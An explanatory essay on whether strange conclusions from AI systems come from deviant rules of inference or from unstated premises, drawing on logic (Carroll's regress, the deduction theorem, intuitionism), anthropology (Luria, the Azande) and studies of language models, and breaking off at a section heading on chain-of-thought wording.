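# Does unfamiliar AI reasoning follow different rules of inference, or only start from different premises?

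## What separates a rule of inference from a premise

The claims that reasoning starts from are its premises, whether or not anyone states them. A rule of inference is a general pattern for getting from premises to a conclusion, whatever the claims are about. When an AI system reaches a conclusion that people find strange, it may be working from premises that people lack or following a rule that people reject. The difference matters in practice because a wrong rule can lead to errors on any subject, unlike a wrong premise about one machine, which leads to errors about that machine.

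Suppose someone tells a language model that if the alarm is sounding, the valve is open, and that the valve is in fact open. The model concludes that the alarm is sounding. This appears to be the fallacy of affirming the consequent, which infers "P" from "if P then Q" and "Q". A maintenance worker could have opened the valve by hand. But the model may also have assumed, without writing it down, that the valve opens only when the alarm sounds. The conclusion would then follow by modus ponens, one of the least controversial rules of inference, which infers "Q" from "if P then Q" and "P". The model's text is the same whether it committed the fallacy or relied on the unstated premise.

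People often make this kind of extra assumption. Morosi, Pantelidou and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the ongoing emergence of human-like reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave 313 people short scenes in Catalan, English, Italian or Spanish. In one scene, Mary has said that Paul will get €50 if he mows the lawn, the lawn has not been mowed, and people are asked whether Paul got the money. In more than 88% of such cases, people took "if" to mean "if and only if", which here implies that Paul did not get the money. The task tests the inference from a false first half to a false second half, so it does not test the alarm argument directly, but both inferences are valid when "if" means "if and only if". Someone who understands the alarm sentence that way makes no logical error in concluding that the alarm is sounding.

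### Five explanations of one conclusion

The model's answer has at least five possible explanations, and they are easy to run together.

The model may simply use a word differently. If it uses "if" to mean "if and only if", its reasoning no longer looks strange once translated, and no disagreement about valves or logic remains. This gets harder to check when a model's chain of thought, the text it writes before its final answer, has drifted from ordinary usage.

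Another possibility is that the words mean what they seem to mean and the model has different premises. Its training text might include manuals for plants in which only the alarm circuit drives the valve. That hidden premise could be true, in which case the people are missing something.

Discovering a different rule of inference would be stranger than discovering a different premise. Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager (2026), in *How LLMs Might Think*, point out that affirming the consequent is a bad rule but still a rule, because it is formal and applies to any content. They claim that a mind could have this rule built in, not that any actual mind does.

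The model may also slip, meaning that it has the right rule but fails to apply it because of some limit of attention, memory or computation. Gottlieb and colleagues draw on an account by the philosophers Jake Quilty-Dunn and Eric Mandelbaum, on which a system has a rule if, without performance errors, the rule would describe every transition within its scope. A system could then have a rule but follow it only a small part of the time, or behave in line with a rule it does not have. If that is right, an error rate alone cannot distinguish a slip from a bad rule. One also has to know what happens to the errors when the limits on the system are eased.

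The last possibility is that the system has no general rule, good or bad, only a patchwork of narrow procedures that together often give good answers. Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2025), in *Position*, looked for something like this in 13 base models, which are trained to predict text but not further trained to follow instructions. One set of 7,600 prompts had a valid form: "If Ann had lunch, then Sam made dinner. Ann had lunch. Therefore,". A matching set of 7,600 affirmed the consequent, with "Sam made dinner" as the second sentence. A procedure that only matches words can complete both. It finds the name that has appeared only once, writes it, and copies the words that followed it before. This gives "Sam made dinner" for the valid prompt and "Ann had lunch" for the invalid one. Most of the models completed most prompts of both forms this way.

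These completions don't establish that the models followed the recipe. A reasoner who took every "if" as "if and only if" would give the same ones, and the experiment did not look inside the models. The models' errors are better evidence. Some models wrote things like "Ann had dinner", which splices two sentences together and follows from no reading of the premises. Chan and colleagues also describe a prompt, not used in the experiment, that would better distinguish the two explanations: "Either Ann had lunch, or Sam made dinner. Sam made dinner. Therefore,". The verbal recipe gives "Ann had lunch", which no sensible reading of "or" supports. They also warn that findings about base models may not apply to models later trained to follow instructions, which are the ones most people use.

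Gottlieb and colleagues argue that if language models think at all, their thinking is probably all association, the way "Paris" brings "France" to mind. On that view, the question of whether these systems follow different rules or start from different premises has no answer, because nothing in them functions as a rule of inference.

The word "premise" may also suggest that the system believes something. Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, argued that a bare language model has no beliefs, properly speaking. It can register that "Burundi" is a likely continuation of "The country to the south of Rwanda is" without knowing where Burundi is. Shanahan accepted "knows" as a convenient shorthand, and a thin notion of premise is enough here. A claim is a premise of a conclusion if the system relies on it, so that removing or reversing the claim changes what the system concludes.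 One can test for that without deciding whether the system believes anything.

### Validity, and principles that fall short of it

An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are. A valid argument can have false premises. The standard way to show that an argument is invalid is to describe a situation in which the premises are true and the conclusion is false, as the maintenance worker does for the alarm.

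Many logicians require more of a valid inference than a conclusion that is true whenever the premises are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logical Consequence* gives the example "Peter is Greg's mother's brother's son; therefore, Peter is Greg's cousin." If the premise is true, the conclusion must be true, but the step depends on what "cousin" means, so many logicians refuse to call it deductively valid. One can describe it as a narrow rule about families, or as an ordinary deduction with an unstated premise that defines cousins. The line between rule and premise therefore depends partly on how one describes the inference.

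Much good reasoning is not deductively valid. The same encyclopedia entry describes an observer who has seen only white swans and infers that Smoothy, a swan, is white. The inference may be reasonable even if Smoothy is black. This report uses "inferential principle" to cover rules of deduction, rules for revising beliefs on evidence, and general ways of extending a pattern to new cases.

The alarm can illustrate the probabilistic kind. An engineer thinks there is a 10% chance that the alarm is sounding. That figure is a prior, the probability given to a claim before the evidence in question arrives. Then the engineer sees the open valve. An update rule is the way a reasoner changes its probabilities when evidence arrives, and the standard one, Bayes' rule, weights each possibility by how strongly it predicted the evidence. Say that the valve is always open when the alarm sounds, and open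 20% of the time when it is silent. The new probability is

0.10 × 1 / (0.10 × 1 + 0.90 × 0.20) ≈ 0.36.

If the valve were open only 1% of the time when the alarm is silent, the same calculation would give about 0.92. So the inference is invalid as a deduction but can be good as a judgment of probability. When a model writes "the alarm is sounding", the sentence may only mean that the alarm is very likely sounding.

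Here too, an unusual premise and an unusual rule can lead to the same conclusion. Suppose a reasoner sees the open valve, keeps the 20% figure and announces a probability of 83%. Its prior may have been 50%, since 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2) is about 0.83. Or its prior may have been 10%, but its update rule ignores priors and compares only how well each possibility predicted the open valve, since 1 / (1 + 0.2) is also about 0.83.

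The sequence 2, 4, 8 shows how inductive principles can differ. Someone who sees doubling continues with 16, while someone who sees gaps of 2 and 4, and expects a gap of 6, continues with 14. Both answers fit the data equally well. A learning system's general tendency to extend the same data in one way rather than another is called its inductive bias.

### Carroll's regress

If premises and rules can produce the same conclusions, it is tempting to treat rules as premises of a very general sort, and to write them all down. Lewis Carroll, in *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, showed in 1895 why this cannot work all the way. The dialogue begins with a fragment of Euclid:

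A. Things equal to the same thing are equal to each other.

B. The two sides of this triangle are equal to the same thing.

Z. The two sides of this triangle are equal to each other.

The Tortoise accepts A and B but not Z, and challenges Achilles to force it, by logic, to accept Z. Achilles thinks he can see what is missing. The Tortoise has not granted the link between the premises and the conclusion, so he asks it to accept one more statement:

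C. If A and B are true, Z must be true.

The Tortoise accepts C and has Achilles write it in his notebook, but still does not accept Z. Achilles protests that Z follows from A, B and C together. The Tortoise replies that this is another "if" statement, and someone might doubt it. Achilles therefore writes it down as D: if A and B and C are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise accepts D too, but asks for E before it will accept Z. Some months later Achilles is still writing, and by the Tortoise's count he has recorded a thousand and one steps and has several million left.

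Achilles keeps supplying claims, and the Tortoise accepts each one but does not infer a further claim from them. Adding another claim to the list cannot replace that inference. Finn (2019), in *The Adoption Problem and Anti-Exceptionalism about Logic*, concludes from this that one cannot use an argument's rules of inference as premises in that same argument.

Finn connects the puzzle with an argument by the philosopher Saul Kripke, which Padró named the adoption problem. In the argument, Harry has never inferred a particular case from a universal statement. He believes that all ravens are black, but he does not conclude that the raven in a dark room is black. Someone then tells him the rule that each instance of a universal statement follows from it. Harry believes this too, but it does not help, because the rule is itself a universal statement, and applying it to ravens takes the ability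 he lacks. If he had that ability, he would not need to be told the rule. Finn argues that modus ponens raises the same problem, since any rule specifies what to do *if* certain conditions hold.

The problem arises only for the most basic rules. A person who can already apply general instructions to particular cases could start affirming the consequent on request. Similarly, a rule of logic written into a language model's instructions is one more premise, and if the model's answers come to conform to it, the model already had some ability to apply stated rules.

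### Trading a rule for a premise

Short of that limit, the trade between rules and premises is remarkably free. The result that makes it exact is the deduction theorem, whose history Franks, in *The Deduction Theorem (before and after Herbrand)*, follows from the nineteenth century on. Write Γ for any stock of premises and ⊢ for "yields by derivation". The theorem is

Γ, A ⊢ B if and only if Γ ⊢ A → B.

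B can be derived from a set of premises Γ together with the assumption A exactly when "if A then B" can be derived from Γ alone. If A → B has been derived from Γ, adding A gives B by modus ponens. For the other direction, we start with a derivation of B from Γ and A, put "if A then" in front of every line, and justify each new line. If a line X was an axiom or a member of Γ, A → X follows from X by the axiom X → (A → X). The line A becomes A → A, which is provable. Where the old derivation used modus ponens to get D from C → D and C, the axiom (A → (C → D)) → ((A → C) → (A → D)) lets us derive A → D from the new lines. The last line is now A → B. Franks notes that the proof needs only these two axioms and modus ponens, so the theorem holds in many logics besides the classical one.

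Now let S stand for "the alarm is sounding" and V for "the valve is open". A reasoner with the bad rule goes from S → V and V straight to S. A reasoner with ordinary rules can get there too, by adding line 3:

1. S → V (given)
2. V (given)
3. (S → V) → (V → S) (added premise)
4. V → S (from 1 and 3, by modus ponens)
5. S (from 2 and 4, by modus ponens)

Line 4 is the assumption from the start of the section, that the valve opens only when the alarm sounds. If the step from lines 1 and 2 to line 5 were legitimate, then by the deduction theorem line 3 would be provable without premises. It is not, so an ordinary reasoner has to add it as a premise. Anyone who saw only lines 1, 2 and 5 could not tell which reasoner wrote them.

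This exchange can't replace every rule, though. Lines 4 and 5 both use modus ponens, and replacing it in the same way would mean adding a premise such as "if S → V and S, then V", which, like Carroll's statement C, is useless without modus ponens. The logician Gottlob Frege's system of 1879 reduced the propositional part of logic to a handful of axioms and this single rule. Gerhard Gentzen's natural deduction, in the 1930s, instead gave each logical word its own rules and needed hardly any axioms. How much of a logic is in its axioms and how much in its rules is therefore largely a matter of design, but a system needs at least one rule to derive anything from its axioms.

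Line 3 replaces only one use of the bad rule, the one about a particular alarm and valve. The rule itself covers every P and Q, so replacing it completely would take a separate premise for every pair of claims that anyone could state. The premise about one valve is harmless and may be true, but a reasoner who held the rule without restriction, alongside the rest of classical logic, could prove anything. For example, since 2 + 2 = 4 is true, it follows on the truth-table reading of "if" that if the moon is made of cheese, then 2 + 2 = 4. By affirming the consequent, the reasoner could then conclude that the moon is made of cheese. So if a mostly sensible system does follow a deviant rule, we should expect the rule to have restrictions, or the system's logic to differ in other ways that limit the damage.

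### A working criterion

A premise covers one case and a rule covers them all, so telling them apart requires looking at more than one case. A difference that comes from a rule should recur across subjects and persist when the premises change, whereas one that comes from a premise should stay within that premise's subject and disappear when the premise is withdrawn.

For the alarm, one would first change the subject and ask whether a bakery is open, given that its lights are on whenever it is open and that they are on now. Then one would put the same form to the model with invented words, about which it can have no special information. A model that reasons badly about valves but correctly about bakeries is probably relying on a belief about valves. Next, one would return to the valve and add that a technician opens it every Tuesday with the alarm silent. This contradicts the hidden premise,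 so a model that relied on the premise should stop drawing the conclusion. The bad rule still applies, since "if S then V" and "V" are both still there. A similar test distinguishes the two reasoners at 83%. If both are told that the alarm sounds on only one day in ten, the one with the unusual prior falls to 36% if it accepts the figure, while the one whose update rule ignores priors stays at 83%.

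The other explanations should produce different patterns. If the cause is slips, errors should be irregular and become less frequent when the problem is shorter or the system has more time. If the cause is a patchwork, changing the order of names or the choice of verbs should change the answer even when the logical form stays the same.

A difference in wording is harder to tell from a difference in rules, because a different use of "if" also recurs across every subject. Morosi and colleagues tested 25 language models on their scenes in late 2025. Twelve kept to the truth table, on which an unmowed lawn leaves the question of Paul's money open. Eight read "if" as "if and only if" throughout, even in "If John is hungry, there is pizza in the oven", where people took the pizza to be there regardless in 57% of cases. Those eight models meet the first half of the criterion for a deviant rule,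 but they may equally well reason correctly and mean something different by "if". So the question of wording has to come first. The principle of charity, an old piece of advice, is to interpret others so that they come out mostly rational and mostly right. It favours looking for a hidden premise or an odd usage before blaming the logic.

The criterion is harder to apply when a premise is very general. The observer of swans might defend the inference about Smoothy by adding the premise that unobserved things resemble observed ones. This is a claim that can be written down, but it behaves like a rule because it applies to swans, valves and stock prices alike, and no single fact would require the observer to give it up.

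Priors can fall anywhere in this range. The engineer's 10% is a belief about one alarm, which the engineer could replace after a glance at the control panel. A prior can also spread probability over every pattern that a sequence of numbers might follow, with more of it on doubling than on growing gaps. That prior expresses an inductive bias as probabilities. It shapes what the reasoner learns from any sequence, yet it is an input to Bayes' rule just as the 10% is. Some cases in between fit neither label well. A model might read "if" as "if and only if" for all machinery and for nothing else, after long exposure to manuals written that way. This could be called a broad premise about machines or a rule with a limited domain, and both descriptions predict the same conclusion about the next valve. A tester can still find out how far the habit extends and what it takes to change it.

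## Whether a reasoner could have a different logic, and how people were judged

Under the principle of charity, an interpreter questions a reasoner's logic last. Some philosophers have argued, much more strongly, that a thinker with a radically different logic is impossible, or at least that nobody could have good evidence of one. Their arguments support starting from the assumption that an unfamiliar reasoner shares most of our logic, and requiring more than a strange conclusion to show otherwise. They aren't strong enough to rule out different rules of inference without testing.

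### Frege's unknown kind of madness

Frege introduced the thought experiment in *Basic Laws of Arithmetic* (1893), while attacking psychologism, the view that the laws of logic describe how people happen to think. He imagined beings whose laws of thought contradict ours. He wrote that a psychologistic logician could only accept this and say that their laws hold for them and ours for us. Frege himself would say they show a "hitherto unknown kind of madness". Philosophers now call these beings logical aliens. *What could be the Great Debt to Frege* (Shieh, 2024) traces the term to a 1986 paper by Thomas Ricketts. A logical alien holds, say, that a claim and its denial can both be true, and stands by this when challenged, unlike someone who reasons badly when tired.

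It is unclear what Frege meant by madness. On a realist reading, he meant error. He compared the laws of truth to boundary stones set in an eternal ground, which our thinking can wash over but cannot displace. The aliens would then be thinking, but mistakenly, in the same sense as people who think the earth is flat. This fits Frege's insistence that logic prescribes how we ought to think, since a prescription that nobody could violate would be pointless. But he also wrote that the laws of logic prescribe how one "ought to think if one is to think at all". Bruno's *Logical and Moral Aliens within Us* connects this phrase with a constitutive reading, on which conforming to logic is part of what makes an activity thinking, so the aliens would only seem to think.

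The constitutive reading is too demanding if taken strictly, because ordinary blunders would then not count as thoughts. *Do Logical Aliens Think?* (2024) defends a softer version, in which a thinker may break the basic laws of logic but must be sensitive to them and acknowledge their authority. Similarly, a chess player who moves a knight illegally by oversight is still playing chess if they take the move back when someone objects, but not if they see nothing wrong with it. If this is right, how a reasoner responds when someone points out a contradiction is better evidence about its logic than the contradiction itself.

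Conant (1991), in *The Search for Logically Alien Thought*, concluded from the constitutive idea that the seemingly deep question of whether logically alien thought is possible is not a question at all. Spinelli sets out the reasoning in *The Logical Alien*, a review of a 2020 volume about Conant's paper. If the basic laws of logic are constitutive of thought, nothing that violates them is a thought, so logically alien thought is impossible. But to call it impossible, or even to wonder whether it is possible, we have to grasp what it would be. On the view of thought that Conant takes over from Frege and Wittgenstein, grasping a thought means grasping how the world would have to be for it to be true, and how for it to be false. There is no way the world could be in which alien thought exists, so people who affirm that there could be logical aliens and people who deny it both fail to say anything.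 As Shieh describes it, this leaves Frege in an awkward position, because the impossibility of aliens is supposed to be the central thesis of his conception of logic, and the sentences that express it are nonsense.

Spinelli doubts the premise about grasping a thought. The philosopher Edmund Husserl distinguished strings like "but or home", which have no meaning, from phrases like "round square", whose meaning is contradictory. We understand "round square" well enough to explain why there can't be any. Likewise, "logically alien thought" might describe something impossible and still mean something. This seems right, and many mathematical proofs support it. A common proof that there is no largest prime, for example, begins by supposing that there is one, and the supposition has to be intelligible for the proof to work.

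The dispute matters less to a tester than it might seem, because it concerns beings that reject even the most basic laws of logic. Output that followed no logic at all would look like noise, and nobody could work out the premises behind it. A tester might instead meet a reasoner that shares most of our logic but departs from it somewhere.

### Why a contradiction counts against the translation

If a linguist's translation manual turns a villager's remark into "It is raining and it is not raining", the villager may believe a contradiction, or the manual may have a word wrong. The American philosopher W. V. Quine thought such a translation was better evidence of an error in the manual than of a contradictory belief. English speakers say "it is and it isn't" about a drizzle, and nobody infers that they have given up the law of non-contradiction.

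Quine's reason is more modest than Frege's. Pearson (2011) explains in *Logic and Intelligibility* that Quine objected to attributing a "pre-logical mentality" to other people only because it means attributing obviously false beliefs to them. A translation manual on which people consistently call red things "blue" is implausible for the same reason. Quine saw no difference in principle between truths of logic and truths of physics. He thought elementary logic was hard to give up because it is near the centre of our web of beliefs. On his view, a deviant logic is therefore an unlikely hypothesis that other evidence might in principle support.

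Donald Davidson gave logic a larger role. In his exercise of radical interpretation, an interpreter starts out knowing only which sentences a speaker holds true and in what circumstances. Those sentences depend on both the meanings of the words and the speaker's beliefs, and the interpreter knows neither. If a speaker says "gavo" as a grey horse goes by, the word might mean "horse", or it might mean "donkey" and the speaker might be mistaken. Any guess about the meaning can survive if the interpreter adjusts the beliefs to match. Davidson's solution, the principle of charity, is to assume that the speaker is mostly right and mostly consistent, work out the meanings on that basis, and only then look for mistakes. The resulting theory of what the speaker's sentences mean has the structure of ordinary logic, with its "not", "and" and "all". According to Pearson, Davidson held that such theories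 are necessary both for interpreting someone as a thinker and for being a thinker. David Chalmers has since extended radical interpretation to AI systems.

*On being "Other-minded"* objects to ruling out logical aliens on such a priori grounds, and argues that the view rests on biases that distort communication. Charity also creates a simpler problem for anyone testing a reasoner, because an interpreter who builds standard logic into the translation will find it there whether or not the reasoner uses it. So we can use charity as a starting point, but not as evidence that the reasoner has our rules.

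### The mathematicians who reject excluded middle

We can check this against actual disputes about logic. The law of excluded middle is that for any claim P, either P or not P. Intuitionist mathematicians, who hold that a mathematical statement is true only if we can prove it, do not accept the law in general.

One classical proof shows what is at stake. It establishes that an irrational number raised to an irrational power can be rational. Take √2 to the power √2, and call it *a*. Either *a* is rational or it isn't. If it is, we have our example. If it isn't, raise *a* to the power √2:

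(√2^√2)^√2 = √2^(√2 × √2) = √2² = 2.

That is rational, so again we have an example. An intuitionist objects to the word "either", because asserting "P or Q" requires being able to prove P or to prove Q, and this argument does neither. The intuitionist still accepts the theorem, because it can be proved another way. Raising √2 to the power log₂ 9 gives 3, and one can show directly that both √2 and log₂ 9 are irrational.

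Intuitionists don't claim that excluded middle is false, either. Suppose it failed for some P, so that not (P or not P). Then P can't hold, because P would give us "P or not P". So we have not P, but this also gives us "P or not P", which contradicts the assumption. Intuitionists accept this argument, which proves not not (P or not P), but they don't cancel the two negations to conclude "P or not P".

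Spinelli remarks that neither classical logicians nor intuitionists seriously think the other side is thinking illogically. An interpreter who, out of charity, never took anyone to reject a classical law would therefore get the intuitionists wrong. A follower of Quine could answer that intuitionists simply mean something different by "or" and "not", and there is a good case for this. In propositional logic, which deals only with words like "and", "or", "not" and "if", a formula is provable classically exactly when its double negation is provable intuitionistically, so every classical theorem of that kind has a counterpart that an intuitionist accepts. One could also describe the difference as a premise, since adding every instance of "P or not P" (the law of excluded middle) to intuitionist logic yields classical logic, and some proof-checking software lists excluded middle as a declared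 axiom.

So even here, where both sides have explained themselves at length, we can describe the disagreement as one about wording, premises or rules. It still behaves like a difference in rules. We can predict which proofs an intuitionist will reject, and the rejections recur across mathematics wherever no method is available for settling the claim. An intuitionist accepts that a particular large number is either prime or not, for example, because a calculation would settle it. We can make these predictions because the two sides share so much else, including modus ponens and non-contradiction. Spinelli suggests that without non-contradiction, even the idea of disagreement might not make sense.

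### The villagers who would not say what colour the bears were

In the early twentieth century, ethnographers and psychologists argued over the same alternatives when judging whole peoples. Luria recalls in *The Making of Mind* that Lucien Lévy-Bruhl thought nonliterate people reasoned by different rules and were indifferent to contradiction. W. H. R. Rivers replied that they followed the same logical laws and differed only in how they sorted the world into categories. Both sides had to rely on anecdotes from explorers and missionaries.

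In the early 1930s Alexander Luria, a Soviet psychologist, went to Uzbekistan and Kirgizia to get better evidence. He talked with people in tea houses and around campfires, and worked the experimental problems into the conversation as riddles. In one, he said that in the far north, where there is snow, all bears are white, and that Novaya Zemlya is in the far north, then asked what colour the bears there were. Illiterate villagers mostly refused to answer. A 37-year-old man said he had seen a black bear and never any other kind. When pressed again, he replied, "We always speak only of what we see". A younger Uzbek who was listening said that, going by Luria's words, the bears there were white, but this did not persuade the older man.

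Luria concluded that these villagers "had not acquired the syllogism as a device for making logical inferences". People with even a little schooling answered at once, and he took this as a sign that social change had altered how they thought.

On the other reading, the villagers followed the rule of inference but did not accept the premise. The 37-year-old said as much when he explained that a man of sixty or eighty who had seen a white bear and told of it could be believed. He apparently held that people may speak about a distant place only after seeing it or hearing about it from a reliable witness. Luria was not such a witness, so it follows that the villager shouldn't answer. That inference is valid, but it starts from a premise that Luria's educated subjects did not share, or had learned to suspend when a teacher asked a question.

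Luria's own results give this reading considerable support. He found that the same people drew all the implied conclusions "according to the rules of logic" when the facts concerned them directly. In another problem, he told villagers that cotton grows well where it is hot and dry, and that England is cold and damp, then asked whether cotton could grow there. Some at first said that they had never been there. When Luria asked them to go by his words alone, they reluctantly said that cotton shouldn't grow in England. That request did not teach them a rule of inference, so those who then answered correctly probably had the ability already. Two of the three obstacles that Luria listed also concern premises. The villagers mistrusted premises that did not come from their own experience, and they took general statements as reports of particular cases.

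The remaining obstacle for Luria was that people treated the syllogism as unconnected sentences, and the evidence for this fits the charitable reading less well. Luria had people repeat a problem before they answered it. One problem stated that no precious metal rusts and that gold is a precious metal, and asked whether gold rusts. One villager remembered it as "Precious metals rust. Precious gold rusts", followed by a string of questions. People who misremember the premise can't be expected to draw the conclusion, but perhaps they misremember it because they don't hear the sentences as parts of an argument. Because of these results, Luria began to prepare people by stressing that the premises were universal and belonged together. The bear and cotton problems came after this change, so the coaching may have helped some villagers reach the right answer about cotton. One could test the bear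 case by taking up the villager's own suggestion, finding an old traveller to vouch for white bears in the north, and asking the villager again about Novaya Zemlya. If he still declined to say, mistrust of the premise would no longer explain it.

### Zande witchcraft

The most disputed case is that of the Azande of Central Africa. The anthropologist E. E. Evans-Pritchard had spent twenty months among them when he published *Witchcraft* (1935). The Azande attributed many misfortunes to witches without denying natural causes. When a granary fell on people sitting in its shade, the Azande accepted that it fell because termites had eaten through its supports, but they used witchcraft to explain why it fell just then on those people.

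The puzzle is about inheritance. French (2011), in *Partial Structures and the Logic of Azande*, sets out the argument roughly like this:

1. All witches, and only witches, have witchcraft substance.
2. A witch's children of the same sex always inherit it.
3. The members of a clan are related through the male line.
4. One man in the clan is a witch.
5. So every man in the clan is a witch.

Evans-Pritchard reported that the Azande saw the sense of this argument but did not accept the conclusion. He thought accepting it would have made their whole notion of witchcraft contradictory.

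The argument isn't valid as it stands, because line 5 also requires the premise that the substance comes only by inheritance. If a man could acquire it another way, he might be the first witch in his family, and his brothers and cousins need not be witches. Western readers who find the step to line 5 obvious are probably assuming that premise without noticing.

The charitable reading is that the Azande reasoned as anyone would but from different premises. Evans-Pritchard took this view of Zande explanations in general. *Understanding a Primitive Society* (Mounce 1973) reports that he thought explaining an event by witches is perfectly logical if there are witches, and that the only trouble is that there are none. The philosopher Merrilee Salmon applied the idea to the inheritance argument. Some Azande answered that argument by saying that the substance does not always work, since it may be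 "cool" in some people, and others by saying that only very close relatives inherit it. *Azande logic versus western logic?* (Triplett 1988) describes this as ordinary reductio ad absurdum, in which one rejects a premise because the conclusion is unacceptable.

Other writers took the case to show a different logic. David Cooper proposed in 1975 that the Azande reasoned about magic in a three-valued logic, in which a claim can be true, false or indeterminate. If the premise about inheritance is indeterminate, the contradiction disappears. Salmon replied that in this logic the denial of an indeterminate claim is also indeterminate, so neither is true. But the Azande held it to be plainly true that not all of them were witches. They could examine a body after death for the substance, and had often found none. French agrees that this rules out Cooper's logic, though not every alternative.

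Newton da Costa, Otávio Bueno and Steven French explored such an alternative in the 1990s. In classical logic, anything follows from a contradiction. From P we can infer "P or Q", and from "P or Q" together with "not P" we can infer Q, whatever Q is. A paraconsistent logic blocks this derivation, so someone who reasoned with such a logic could hold contradictory beliefs about witches without having to accept every other claim. In his 2011 paper, French prefers a different account, in which the Azande regarded their witchcraft beliefs as only partly true and open to further interpretation, much as a non-physicist holds beliefs about electricity.

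A classical reasoner who hasn't noticed a contradiction behaves much like a paraconsistent reasoner who has. They should respond differently once someone points it out, because the classical reasoner will give up a belief. The evidence on the Azande is mixed. Their replies about cool substance and close relatives look like the classical response. Jennings disagrees in *Zande Logic and Western Logic*, and French reports his objection that individuals improvised these replies, which were not part of established Zande thought. A second contradiction concerns vengeance. When a family used magic to avenge a death, they regarded the person it killed as a witch, but that person's own relatives blamed another witch and avenged the death in turn. Evans-Pritchard raised the objection, and the Azande saw it and weren't bothered. But families kept the names of their victims secret, so hardly anyone could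 connect the two deaths. The princes could, and one of them, Gangura, smiled and admitted that all was not well with the system.

The best evidence that the Azande did not have an entirely different logic comes from their poison oracle. They put a question to it by giving poison to a chicken, then checked the verdict with a second chicken. The verdict stood only if one chicken died and the other survived. Otherwise the results contradicted each other, and the Azande threw out the verdict. People who saw nothing wrong with contradictions would have no use for this check. So if the Azande did follow a different logic, they applied it only to some subjects, which is what we would expect if they differed in their premises.

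Another diagnosis, from Sorensen's *Zande Sorites* (2014), is that the inheritance argument is a sorites, the kind of argument that moves by small steps from one grain of sand to a heap. Each step from father to son seems fine, but a long enough chain of them leads to an absurd conclusion. Philosophers still disagree about what is wrong with such arguments. If the Azande rejected the conclusion without being able to fault any single step, they reacted as most people do to a sorites.

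Peter Winch thought the whole discussion rested on a misunderstanding. In a passage that *Synopsis of Winch* quotes, he denied that Zande notions of witchcraft were a theory aimed at a "quasi-scientific understanding of the world". In his view, the European is mistaken to press these notions to a contradiction, where they would not naturally go. On this view, Zande statements about witchcraft are not the kind of premises that critics took them for. Mounce points out that one can test this. If the oracle's verdicts were not meant as claims about what is the case, their failure shouldn't matter to anyone. But the Azande went to some trouble to explain failures away, saying that the poison was bad or the operator was unclean. They also checked the verdicts. That is strong evidence that they took the verdicts as statements of fact.

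### Henle and the errors of educated people

Psychologists have recorded apparent errors of logic in students for about a century. In *On the relation between logic and thinking*, Mary Henle (1962) offered a charitable explanation. She argued that people who seem to reason invalidly have often dropped, added or altered a premise, and then reasoned correctly from the premises they ended up with. She added that sometimes they have not accepted the task of judging validity. Counihan (2008), in *Looking for logic in all the wrong places*, describes Henle's paper as well known for the claim that interpretation can account for all seeming errors of reasoning.

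Many people accept invalid arguments like "All A are B. All C are B. So all C are A." On Henle's approach, they may have converted the first premise, taking "All A are B" to mean that all B are A as well, which would make the conclusion follow. In 1935, Robert Woodworth and Saul Sells proposed a rival account, the atmosphere effect, in which two premises that begin with "all" make a conclusion with "all" sound right, and people accept it without using any logic, good or bad. Stratton (1967), in *Atmosphere and Conversion Errors in Syllogistic Reasoning with Contextual Material*, presents conversion and atmosphere as competing explanations of the same predictable mistakes.

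To separate them, we need arguments that stay invalid even when their premises are converted. One is "Some doctors are smokers. Some smokers are teenagers. So some doctors are teenagers." Converting these premises adds nothing, because "some doctors are smokers" already implies "some smokers are doctors". Conversion therefore can't explain why someone would accept the conclusion. The psychologist Dickstein counted 32 invalid forms of syllogism on which conversion can't explain people's errors. He traced those errors to other causes, including a failure to consider hypothetical possibilities. In this example, the possibility is that the doctors who smoke and the teenagers who smoke are different people.

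This is a serious problem for the idea that altered premises explain every error, but it does not refute it, because a person might have read the second premise as "some of *those* smokers are teenagers", which would make the argument valid. Researchers can test this by having people restate the premises in their own words, or draw them as overlapping circles, before they judge the conclusion. If people get the premises right and still misjudge the conclusion, the error is in their reasoning.

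The choice between the two readings can have practical consequences. Counihan discusses a 1999 paper in which Ruth Byrne and colleagues partly blamed the Chernobyl disaster on a failure of modus tollens, the rule that infers "not P" from "if P then Q" and "not Q". If the test was to continue, the turbine had to be spinning fast enough to generate emergency power. It wasn't, and the operators continued anyway. Counihan points out that Byrne and colleagues also suggest the workers may have wondered whether they had to follow the safety procedure exactly in such a case. If so, they did not accept the conditional as it stood, and their mistake was to think that an exception was allowed, which a course in logic would not have corrected.

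### When charity explains too much

The obvious objection to this method is that some added premise will always make a bad argument valid, as one did for the alarm and the valve. So the fact that a hidden premise would make someone's reasoning valid is no evidence that they hold it. An interpreter who relies on that fact alone could never discover a real difference in logic, or even an ordinary mistake.

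An added premise has to be testable apart from the argument it rescues. If people really believe that only close relatives inherit witchcraft substance, the belief should also show in whom they suspect and whom they leave alone. Evans-Pritchard recorded that in practice the Azande regarded only the close paternal kinsmen of a known witch as witches, so this premise has independent support. The claim that the substance is sometimes "cool" is more doubtful, since people could say it of any relative they preferred not to accuse. It would be better supported if they were willing to say whose substance was cool before an accusation made the answer convenient. A conditional written to fit the argument, such as "if these premises are true, this conclusion is true", is the weakest addition because it has no consequences outside that argument.

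The amount of charity an interpreter extends can also vary. French describes a five-level scale from the philosopher Paul Thagard and the psychologist Richard Nisbett. The strictest level is never to translate anyone as contradicting themselves. Thagard and Nisbett rejected it because they saw no more reason to expect other peoples to share our attitude to formal logic than our attitude to empirical science. French favours a proposal by the philosopher David Henderson, in which interpretation proceeds in stages. The interpreter first uses charity to get a first translation of everyday sentences about things that everyone can see. After that, the interpreter tries to attribute beliefs and inferences that can be explained, whether or not they are correct. At that stage, the interpreter can conclude that someone has committed a plain fallacy, if they can explain why this person would commit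 it here.

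## Checking whether only the wording is unfamiliar

A small language model was solving a school arithmetic problem in which Siobhan has 2 fewer jewels than Aaron. After correctly working out that Aaron has 25, it wrote "2 - 25 = 23" in its chain of thought and gave the right answer, 23. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026) includes this among its examples of how a model's language changes during training. Taken literally, the line is false arithmetic and could suggest a strange rule for subtraction, but perhaps the model just writes the numbers in the order in which the sentence mentions them, so that "2 - 25" means "2 fewer than 25".

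Different wording is the first of the five explanations to check. It is also worth finding out early whether the strange text affects the answer at all, because text that has no effect on the answer is a poor guide to how the model reached it.

### Translating the text and then removing it

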